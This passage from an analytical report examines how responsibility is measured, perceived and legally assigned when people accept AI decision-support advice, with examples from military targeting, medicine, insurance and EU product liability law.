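Formal authority does not raise a person's score on this measure. Someone who has full power to reject but never uses it scores 0, which is a useful warning for an organisation that relies on her as a safeguard.

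However, the score doesn't measure care or good judgement. A caseworker who decides by tossing a coin gets the highest possible score, because the advice doesn't help anyone predict her decisions. One who rejects everything scores 0, because her decisions are completely predictable, and so does one who checks each file thoroughly and always agrees because the program is always right. If the program's errors are spread evenly over both recommendations, a caseworker who rejects exactly the 10 per cent that are wrong gets the same 0.47 as one who rejects 10 per cent at random.

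Douer and Meyer also calculated the share that an ideally rational person would have in the outcome. In their example, an operator helps a weapon system to tell targets from other objects. The better the system is than the operator, the more she should rely on it and the smaller her share. If it is more than twice as good at telling targets from other objects, her share falls below 20 per cent. They conclude that a policy of keeping a human in the loop can be misleading, since that person may be held responsible for outcomes she hardly affected.

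In this model, approval mode and veto mode can give the same score because the human makes the final decision in both. But the model leaves out time, so it doesn't cover cases in which the person responds too late.

### Measured and felt contribution

In *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (Douer and Meyer, 2019), 60 students played quality inspectors. Each saw rectangles of different heights and had to reject the defective ones, which were taller on average. A red or green light showed how a system had classified each item. Every student worked with two systems, one right 69 per cent of the time and the other 87 per cent. For half of the students, the researchers made the heights hard to tell apart, so that the students' own ability matched the weaker system's. The other half's ability matched the better system's.

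| Student's own ability | System | Predicted share | Measured share | Felt contribution (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Weaker | 69% | 77% | 4.3 |
| Low | Better | 12% | 46% | 2.5 |
| High | Weaker | 87% | 85% | 4.9 |
| High | Better | 47% | 60% | 3.9 |

The prediction was far too low for the weaker students who used the better system. They overestimated themselves and went against its advice much more than they should have. They would have done better by ignoring the rectangles and following the light, so their larger share made the results worse.

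In a second experiment, 30 students with low ability used a system set to catch nearly every defect, which also flagged 65 per cent of the good items. Their share was 85 per cent, compared with 43 per cent when the system's threshold suited their own priorities. People apparently contribute more when they disagree with the designers about which mistakes matter most.

On average, the students' sense of their contribution closely followed their measured share. But it depended more on how good they thought the system was than on what they had done. If that is also true outside the laboratory, a vendor's praise for its product could make users feel less responsible without changing what they do.

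These ratings came from statements about using the system and managing without it, so they reflect how much the students felt they contributed more than how guilty they felt. The students also rated a statement in moral terms, that a human aided by the system "remains responsible for the classification process". Average agreement was 5.9 out of 7 for the weaker system. For the better system, it was 5.0 among the stronger students and 4.3 among the weaker ones. But misclassifying a rectangle has no serious consequences, and people may feel very differently about a decision that hurts someone.

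### How observers divide blame

A follow-up to the inspector experiment used 30 pairs of students. One student in each pair did the task while the other sat behind and watched (Douer and Meyer, 2020, *Judging One's Own or Another Person's Responsibility in Interactions With Automation*). Those doing the task rated their own contribution at 4.5 with the weaker system and 2.5 with the better one. The watchers rated it at 4.2 and 3.1, so they saw less difference between the systems. Douer and Meyer warn that managers may make the same mistake and blame people who were right to trust a good system.

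Longin, Bahrami and Deroy (2023), in *Intelligence brings responsibility*, asked 746 people about a driver whose AI assistant could only give warnings, by voice or by vibrating the steering wheel. Participants rated responsibility on a scale from −100 to 100. After a crash, they rated the driver 28 points lower and the assistant 47 points higher if the assistant had been active than if it had been inactive. They still rated the driver 68 points higher than the active assistant. When the driver avoided the crash, participants gave the driver and the assistant about equal credit. The assistant got much more credit for success than blame for failure, though participants described it as a tool in both cases.

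In a smaller study with 194 people, a device without AI gave the same warnings, and Longin and colleagues report that the device and the driver did not share responsibility. The device's rating is clear evidence for this, because it didn't rise when the device was active. The driver's rating is weaker evidence, because it fell by 17 points. That fall wasn't statistically significant in the researchers' model, but it was more than half the size of the fall with AI.

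People can also recognise that someone had little control and blame him anyway. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, participants put most of the blame on the driver and less on the car and its manufacturer, even though they accepted that the automation had made him less able to avoid the crash. This is very close to what Elish describes. A driver does more than accept advice, though, so the result may not apply to a caseworker.

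Meier, Wylie and Laham, in *Who's to Blame?*, studied cases in driving, medicine and war in which a person and a machine both acted autonomously. Their 628 participants blamed whichever had broken a norm, and did not treat machines differently from people. In one of the three studies, blaming one reduced the blame for the other, so participants seemed to treat blame as a fixed amount to divide. The case of the two men on the bridge suggests this is a mistake. If the public thinks this way about advice too, the reviewer will be blamed less when people blame "the algorithm", and so will the company that sold the program when people blame the reviewer.

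Only one of these studies comes close to testing nominal approval. Liu and Li (2026), in *AI involvement scenarios and perceived responsibility attribution in a human–AI legal decision*, gave 300 adults one of three versions of a story about a legal decision that gave too little weight to mitigating facts. In the first version, the AI searched documents. In the second, it made a recommendation that the human reviewer could inspect and change. In the third, it did most of the analysis, and the reviewer mainly looked for obvious procedural errors before confirming. The average rating of the reviewer's responsibility fell from 5.56 out of 7 in the first version to 4.44 in the second and 3.87 in the third, while the AI's rose from 1.99 to 3.22 and 4.76.

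The versions changed the AI's task, the reviewer's authority and his chances to intervene at once, so the study can't show which of these mattered. The records also don't explain why the researchers left out 18 of the 318 people they recruited. The fall in blame is large enough to take seriously, but participants had read exactly how little the reviewer did, whereas after a real mistake the public may learn only that a person approved the decision.

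## Who is answerable in law when accepted advice was wrong?

A person who accepts wrong advice can be morally at fault without breaking any law, and a government or company may owe compensation even if nobody was at fault. In war, legal responsibility depends mainly on whether the people who planned an attack did enough to check it. In medicine, it depends on whether the doctor acted as a competent doctor would. Separate rules apply to the maker of the software, and the European Union has recently rewritten its rules.

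### What must a commander check?

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, states that the law of armed conflict binds the people who use a system, not the system. Software may do technical work, but whoever plans, decides on or carries out an attack must judge whether it is lawful, and remains answerable for that judgement.

The main duties are in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. "Those who plan or decide upon an attack" must do everything feasible to verify that the target is not civilian. They must choose weapons and methods that minimize civilian harm, and they must call off the attack if the target turns out to be civilian. The United States, Israel and Iran have not ratified the protocol, but the ICRC considers these duties customary law, which binds every state.

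A target recommendation fulfils none of these duties by itself. The ICRC wants users to compare it with all other information reasonably available, and never to treat it as the only basis for a legal assessment. It calls someone who attacks relying only on the software's output a "human rubber stamp". The ICRC describes its own recommendations to users as preliminary, and no treaty contains them in this form. But they follow fairly directly from the duty to verify, because a user who merely accepts the output has not verified it.

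How much checking is feasible depends on the circumstances, including military ones. An air-defence crew with a missile approaching can check very little, while staff who prepare a target list over several weeks can check a lot. It is harder to judge a commander who creates the time pressure himself, by ordering attacks on 1,000 targets a day with enough staff to check 400. He could argue that speed has military value and that no more checking was feasible at that speed. If the law always accepted this argument, commanders could reduce their duty to verify by attacking faster. The argument should therefore succeed only when something about the enemy or the battle required the speed.

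The same duty can require people to use software. The ICRC suggests tools that track where civilians are or recognise protective emblems, and a commander who has a quick and reliable tool of this kind will find it hard to explain not using it. CNN's sources said officials bypassed alerts about old intelligence before the strike on the school in Minab. If the sources are right, it is difficult to see how those officials did everything feasible.

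Some American lawmakers want a more specific rule. Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) describes a House bill, introduced in July, that would require commanders to verify AI-generated targets using a non-AI source. That check could have failed at Minab, because the Defense Intelligence Agency's outdated record was a non-AI source and would have confirmed that the school was a military target. A second source helps only if it doesn't share the first one's mistake, whether or not either uses AI.

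Human Rights Watch's *Addressing artificial intelligence in the military domain* (2026) calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system as the basis for targeting decisions. The ICRC does not call for one, because it thinks well-designed tools, used carefully, may reduce harm to civilians.

### Doubt and a score of 91 per cent

Additional Protocol I also requires an attacker to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt about whether that person is one. A similar presumption protects homes, schools and places of worship. The protocol doesn't define how much doubt is enough, and when Britain ratified it, the government declared that it understood the rule on persons to apply only to substantial doubt. In 2003 the international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia asked whether it was reasonable, given the information the attacker had, to believe that the target was a combatant.

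An officer can't tell from a confidence score alone how likely a label is to be wrong. The model that labelled a farmer's lorry a rocket launcher reported 91 per cent confidence. That figure might mean that it recognises 91 per cent of launchers. If it also mislabels 2 per cent of other vehicles as launchers, and 100 of the 20,000 vehicles in an area are launchers, it would correctly label 91 launchers and wrongly label 398 other vehicles. Only 91 of the 489 vehicles it labelled as launchers, or 19 per cent, would be real launchers. An officer who knew this would have plenty of doubt about the label.

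The presumption also applies only when someone has a doubt. Staff who trusted the record on the Minab site had no reason to ask whether the building was a school, so the special protection for schools didn't help. The duty to verify matters more because it applies even when people feel certain.

Anna Rosalie Greipl, who drafted the Geneva Academy's report on military decision-making, gives another example in the Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025). A system that looks for threats by analysing how people walk may flag a disabled civilian whose gait or walking aid was missing from its training data. If the officer also finds the movement suspicious, the error will probably go unnoticed. Greipl argues that the law of armed conflict assumes a rational decision-maker in control of his tools, and that no such person exists. She thinks that time limits and similar restrictions on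 users may help but won't be enough, because the system's assumptions are built in long before anyone uses it.

### Can software recommend that an attack is proportionate?

Even an attack on a military target is unlawful if the commander expects it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage. Some lawyers argue that software is unfit to recommend whether the harm would be excessive. Lives and military advantage have no common unit, and "excessive", unlike a speed limit, calls for judgement in context. A model trained on past attacks would reproduce how often commanders approved similar ones, but past approval doesn't show that a new attack is justified.

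Tools that supply information are easier to defend. According to the ICRC, some armed forces already use computers to estimate civilian casualties, and commanders treat the estimate as one source among several. Software that matches weapons to targets may also help a commander find a less harmful way to attack.

Information can be hard to distinguish from a recommendation, however. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, American commanders needed the defence secretary's approval for any strike that they expected to kill more than 30 civilians. The limit determined who made the decision, not whether the strike was lawful. But if staff start treating everything below such a limit as acceptable, an estimate of 29 works as a recommendation to attack.

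The argument against recommendations is convincing if the software gives the commander only the word "proportionate". If it instead set out the expected harm, the advantage and how other commanders had decided similar cases, he could use it much as he uses a legal adviser. He would still have to decide for himself, which a one-word verdict at the top of the page would make harder.

### Does an approval button show control?

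Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reports that witnesses told Congress on 16 September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions. They spoke at *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain*, a hearing held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body that can't pass laws itself. The five witnesses included representatives of Amnesty International and Human Rights Watch, so critics were well represented.

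An approval button serves a legal purpose because it records who authorised the attack and when. Without that record, a court might not know whose conduct to examine. But Article 57 requires verification, and a click doesn't show whether the person verified anything.

If an officer takes four seconds to approve a strike that an AI system recommended, the public may see him as the one responsible. But in a criminal trial, the speed of his approval would support his defence, because it suggests that he didn't know whom he was attacking.

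### War crimes and honest mistakes

Most of the relevant war crimes require more than carelessness. The statute of the International Criminal Court (ICC) makes it a crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians, or to launch an attack knowing that it will cause civilian harm clearly excessive in relation to the expected military advantage. In general, a person must mean to cause a result or be aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events", a phrase ICC judges have read as virtual certainty. An honest mistake about the facts is a defence if it means the person lacked the required intent or knowledge.

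An officer who believes a wrong recommendation usually commits no crime under the statute, even if he could have found the error by looking quickly at the file. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia was somewhat stricter, holding that a person attacks civilians "wilfully" if he is reckless, which roughly means that he knows of a serious risk and goes ahead anyway. It held that negligence was not enough.

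On 3 October 2015 an American gunship fired on a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, killing 42 people. The crew was looking for a different building, which Taliban fighters had occupied. The aircraft's targeting system had first pointed to an empty field, so the crew searched by eye and chose the hospital because it resembled the description. The system later pointed to the correct building, but the crew kept to their choice. American investigators found that some of those involved had broken the law of armed conflict. The military disciplined 16 people but prosecuted none, and the general in charge explained that the term "war crime" is typically reserved for intentional acts.

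Nominal approval makes an officer's knowledge harder to prove, because he has looked at less information about each target. A prosecutor could instead rely on the whole series of approvals. If an officer approves several hundred names after hearing that a tenth are wrong, the prosecutor could argue that the officer knew he would hit civilians in the ordinary course of events. The defence would answer that he aimed each attack at someone he thought was probably a militant, and never at civilians as such. No international court appears to have decided the point.

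National military law can fill part of the gap. American law, for instance, punishes negligent dereliction of duty, though much less severely than a war crime.

### Commanders and states

Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of crimes that his subordinates commit if he knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. "Should have known" covers carelessness, but the doctrine still requires a crime by a subordinate. If the officer who clicked "accept" lacked the necessary intent, the commander is not liable under this doctrine, however carelessly he organised the work. Prosecutors would have to show that the commander himself had the necessary knowledge, perhaps because he had read the error reports and kept the 20-second checks.

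Evidence of who knew what may be scattered. Blanchard and Bruun describe a "many hands problem", in which a system's behaviour reflects decisions by many people, from its design to its use. They expect decision support to make it harder to trace how forces came to attack a target, especially when the system's outputs enter early in the targeting cycle. By the time of the strike, nobody may recognise that an entry in a database began as a program's guess.

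State responsibility avoids most of these difficulties. A state answers for everything its armed forces do, including what they do against orders, and nobody has to prove that a particular soldier was at fault. The state must make full reparation if it broke a rule. It can argue that it broke none, because the duty is to do everything feasible, not to avoid every mistake. But a court can look at the whole organisation, including its staffing, its databases and the time it allowed per target.

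State responsibility is hard to enforce because international courts need a state's consent to hear a case against it, and victims can rarely sue a foreign government over combat. After the USS *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, Iran took the United States to the International Court of Justice. They settled in 1996, and the United States paid 61.8 million dollars for the Iranian victims without admitting liability. After the Kunduz airstrike, the American military offered condolence payments of about 6,000 dollars for each person killed.

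Relatives of people killed on the airliner also sued the United States and companies that had helped build the ship's Aegis combat system. An American appeals court dismissed the claims in 1992 because they arose from combat. Suppliers of military decision support are therefore much less likely to be held liable to the victims of a wrong recommendation than suppliers of hospital software are.

### When is a doctor negligent?

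A patient who sues a doctor for malpractice usually has to show that the doctor fell below the standard of care and that this caused an injury. The standard is roughly what a competent doctor in the same field would have done. It doesn't depend on intent, so a doctor who carelessly accepts a system's wrong advice can be liable even if they acted in good faith.

In a 2019 article in *JAMA*, the law professors Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen worked out how this applies to AI advice. The advice may be correct or wrong, and the doctor may accept or reject it. The legal result also depends on whether the advice agreed with standard care:

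| Advice and response | Advice agreed with standard care | Advice departed from standard care |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, accepted | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |
| Correct, rejected | Injury, liability | Injury, no liability |
| Wrong, accepted | Injury, no liability | Injury, liability |
| Wrong, rejected | No injury, no liability | No injury, no liability |

Suppose the standard dose of a drug is 10 milligrams, and a program recommends 20 for a particular patient. If 20 is right and the doctor gives 10, the patient suffers but the doctor isn't liable, because she did what her colleagues would have done. If 20 is wrong and she gives 20, she is liable. So whenever the program recommends something other than standard care, she is legally safe if she ignores it.

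Price, Gerke and Cohen concluded that the law encourages doctors to use AI mainly to confirm decisions they would have made anyway. That would waste much of AI's value, since software that only recommends standard care can't improve on that care. They expected the incentive to weaken if following AI advice became part of standard care, as happens with other technologies once most doctors use them.

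### What mock jurors decided

In the United States, juries decide many malpractice cases, and they may not follow the table. Kevin Tobia, Aileen Nielsen and Alexander Stremitzer tested this in a 2021 study of a representative sample of 2,000 American adults. They randomly assigned each person one of four stories, in which an AI system recommended standard or non-standard care, the doctor accepted or rejected the recommendation, and the treatment harmed the patient. Participants then assessed whether the doctor had acted reasonably.

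When the system recommended standard care, participants judged the doctor more favourably if she had accepted the advice, as predicted in the table. But when it recommended non-standard care, rejecting the advice and giving standard care didn't protect her in the same way. Participants seem to have considered both whether the treatment was standard and whether the doctor had accepted the software's advice, and a doctor who rejected non-standard advice met only the first criterion.

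Michael Bernstein and colleagues (2025) studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. Their 1,334 participants read about a patient who was suing a radiologist over either a missed brain bleed or a missed cancer. Some read that no AI was involved, some that the software had also missed the problem, and some that the software had found it and the radiologist had disagreed. The table shows how many sided with the patient:

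| | Brain bleed | Cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56.3% | 65.2% |
| AI also missed it | 50.0% | 63.5% |
| AI found it, radiologist disagreed | 72.9% | 78.7% |

The share who sided against the radiologist rose by 16.6 percentage points for the bleed and 13.5 for the cancer when she had rejected a correct AI finding. It fell by only 6.3 and 1.7 points when she had agreed with the software's mistake, and neither drop was statistically significant. A radiologist who misses something therefore faces a serious legal risk if the software flagged it, and gets little or no protection if the software missed it too.

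Two other groups learned how often the software was wrong. In one, the software had missed the problem, and participants read that only 1 per cent of the scans it cleared were abnormal. In the brain-bleed case, this reduced the share who sided with the patient from 50 to 34 per cent. A radiologist's lawyer would therefore want to tell the jury about error rates, but can do so only if the hospital or the maker has measured them.

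Both studies suggest that rejecting advice can carry more legal risk than following it, but neither shows that it always does. The radiologist in Bernstein and colleagues' study never followed a false alarm, although doing so can also injure a patient, for example through unnecessary surgery. Every story in both studies began with an injury, so participants didn't see the many cases in which a doctor rejected bad advice and the patient was unharmed. Participants also decided without expert witnesses or other jurors, and most real claims never reach a jury.

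If doctors believe the results anyway, they may accept more alerts to protect themselves, which would make their power to reject advice less useful. A radiologist who expects half of the software's warnings to be false may still recall every patient it flags, because each dismissed warning could become evidence against her. Her patients would then undergo extra scans and biopsies.

### Court decisions in 2025 and 2026

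No published decision from these years appears to settle whether a doctor is negligent if she accepts wrong advice from a machine-learning model. The two closest American rulings concern health insurers, and both came at an early stage, when judges assume the plaintiffs' allegations are true.

In February 2025 a federal judge in Minnesota let part of a case against UnitedHealth continue. The plaintiffs say the insurer stopped paying for nursing care based on a program, nH Predict, that predicted how long patients would need it. UnitedHealth says the program only guides its staff. The surviving claims rest on the insurance documents, which promised that clinical staff and doctors would make these decisions.

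A month later, a federal judge in California let part of a similar case against Cigna continue. Cigna's software flagged claims for refusal, and doctors allegedly signed the refusals in batches without opening the files, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. Cigna describes the software as a simple sorting tool. As in the UnitedHealth case, the plaintiffs rely on a promise that a doctor would decide.

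These cases may offer a way to challenge nominal approval without proving medical negligence. If a company promises that a professional will decide, it may break that promise when the professional spends only 1.2 seconds on the decision, even if most of the refusals were correct. But only people with a contract can make this argument, and neither judge has decided what happened.

### The maker's liability in Europe

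The EU's revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, a maker must compensate people injured by a defective product, even if the maker took every care. The directive explicitly covers software, which the 1985 law had left uncertain, whether the software runs on a hospital's own computers or over the internet.

A program is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect. Courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use it and whether it can keep learning after sale. Expected use matters for advice because makers know that busy people accept recommendations too readily. A maker who tells users in the manual to "always verify" can't safely assume that they will.

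A patient would struggle to prove a defect in a neural network, but the directive helps her in two ways. If she presents a plausible case, the court can order the maker to disclose relevant evidence, and the court presumes a defect if the maker refuses. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the court can also presume a defect or its causal link to the injury, provided she shows that the defect or link is likely. The maker can try to rebut the presumption.

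The law is less clear about when bad advice counts as a defect. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on the case of an Austrian woman who suffered a toxic reaction after following a newspaper's health tip. The tip said to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours, when it should have said minutes. The court held that the newspaper was not a defective product, because the advice was a service unrelated to the paper it was printed on. The new directive likewise excludes mere information, such as the content of an e-book. A dosing program is different because it calculates an answer for a particular patient, so a wrong dose is probably a defect in the software. A language model that repeats a false statement from a medical website is closer to the newspaper.

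The European Commission had also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022, for claims that depend on someone's fault. It would have let courts presume that a careless act caused an AI system's harmful output. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, so national negligence law still governs claims against the doctor or hospital. The withdrawal matters less for decision support than it might seem, because the proposal's preamble excluded harm that followed a human assessment if the AI had only provided information or advice. The preamble's grounds were that people could trace such harm to the human, but this does not account for how little of an AI system's advice a reviewer may be able to check.

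### The defence that a professional decided

Makers of decision-support software can argue in their defence that it only gave advice and that a qualified person chose to follow it. Palantir made a public version of this argument in its reply about Minab, saying that other people are responsible for the data and for spotting gaps.

Under the new EU directive, a maker's liability to an injured person is not reduced when somebody else also contributed to the harm. If a defective program recommends ten times the right dose, a doctor carelessly accepts it, and the patient's damages are 100,000 euros, the patient can claim the whole amount from the maker. The maker may then try to recover part of it from the doctor or hospital under national law. But the maker can still argue that the program wasn't defective, or that the doctor would have given the same dose without it.

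American makers have more protection. Under the learned intermediary doctrine, which courts developed for prescription drugs, a maker can fulfil its duty to warn patients by warning their doctor. A software maker could argue that it disclosed the program's weaknesses and the doctor ignored them. But the doctrine concerns warnings, so it should not excuse a badly designed program or a known weakness that the maker did not disclose.

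American courts have also rejected simpler versions of the defence outside medicine. Workday, which sells software for screening job applicants, argued that employers make the hiring decisions. In 2024 a federal judge in California let a discrimination case against it continue, reasoning that the software took part in those decisions by recommending some applicants and rejecting others. In August 2025 a Florida jury found Tesla one-third responsible for a fatal crash that happened while its Autopilot system was in use, and assigned the other two-thirds to the driver, who had admitted looking for his dropped phone. The case is only a rough guide because Autopilot steers the car instead of just advising the driver, but the jury still held the company partly responsible when a careless driver had trusted its product too much.

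Dividing responsibility between the doctor and the maker seems better than giving all of it to one side. A doctor can catch an absurd dose, but only the maker can find out that its program gives wrong doses to patients with kidney disease. If the maker could always blame the doctor, it would have less reason to look for such errors.

### Which records show why someone accepted?

All of these claims depend on evidence about a decision that may have taken seconds. A log with the entry "accepted, 14:02" identifies the person but doesn't explain the acceptance. To reconstruct it, an investigator would need:

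- the version of the software and its settings, including thresholds and whether it was in approval or veto mode,
- the data it used, with the date and source of each item,
- the output exactly as it appeared on the screen, since a language model may word it differently if someone runs it again,
- what the software filtered out or scored just below the threshold,
- which supporting material the person opened, and for how long,
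- the other cases that person handled in the same hour, and any quota or deadline,
- what the person did, with a reason if they gave one,
- what happened afterwards.

Suppose a log shows that an officer accepted a target four seconds after it appeared, never opened the satellite images, and had approved 90 others that hour. His approval was almost certainly nominal, and the workload is a reason to investigate the people who set it. If he had instead spent ten minutes on the images, but the newest was three years old, investigators would turn to whoever maintained the data. Without the log, they couldn't tell the two cases apart. Screen time is only a rough guide, though, because an officer may leave a file open without reading it.

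Many programs ask for a reason only when someone rejects their advice, as drug alerts often do. The record then contains the doctor's reasons for every refusal and none for her acceptances, so a lawyer will find it easier to attack the refusals. In 1983, for example, the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov declined to report a warning of five American missiles as a real attack. The warning turned out to be caused by sunlight reflecting off clouds. He later said that if he had passed it on, "nobody would have said a word against it" (quoted in Arab News' *As AI enters warfare, who is responsible when machines get it wrong?*). His superiors reprimanded him, reportedly for faults in his logbook. It would be fairer to ask for reasons in a random sample of acceptances as well, or in every case where the stakes are high.

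Organisations also need to keep the records long enough for an injured person to use them in a lawsuit. The EU's AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the automatic logs for at least six months. Under the new Product Liability Directive, an injured person generally has to sue within three years of learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, and within ten years of the product going on sale. A hospital that deletes its logs as soon as the AI Act allows could destroy the evidence long before a patient discovers that a program missed her cancer.

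In armed forces, the organisation under investigation usually controls the evidence. The ICRC recommends reviews after each use of AI-DSS to examine how reliable the output was and how people responded to it. It also wants forces to suspend a system that has caused problems until they have fixed and retested it, but it doesn't ask them to publish the reviews' findings. A provision in the House's defence bill would require the Pentagon to give the Armed Services Committee its final report on Minab within 30 days of completing it, The Straits Times reports. The Pentagon could therefore delay disclosure by keeping the investigation open.
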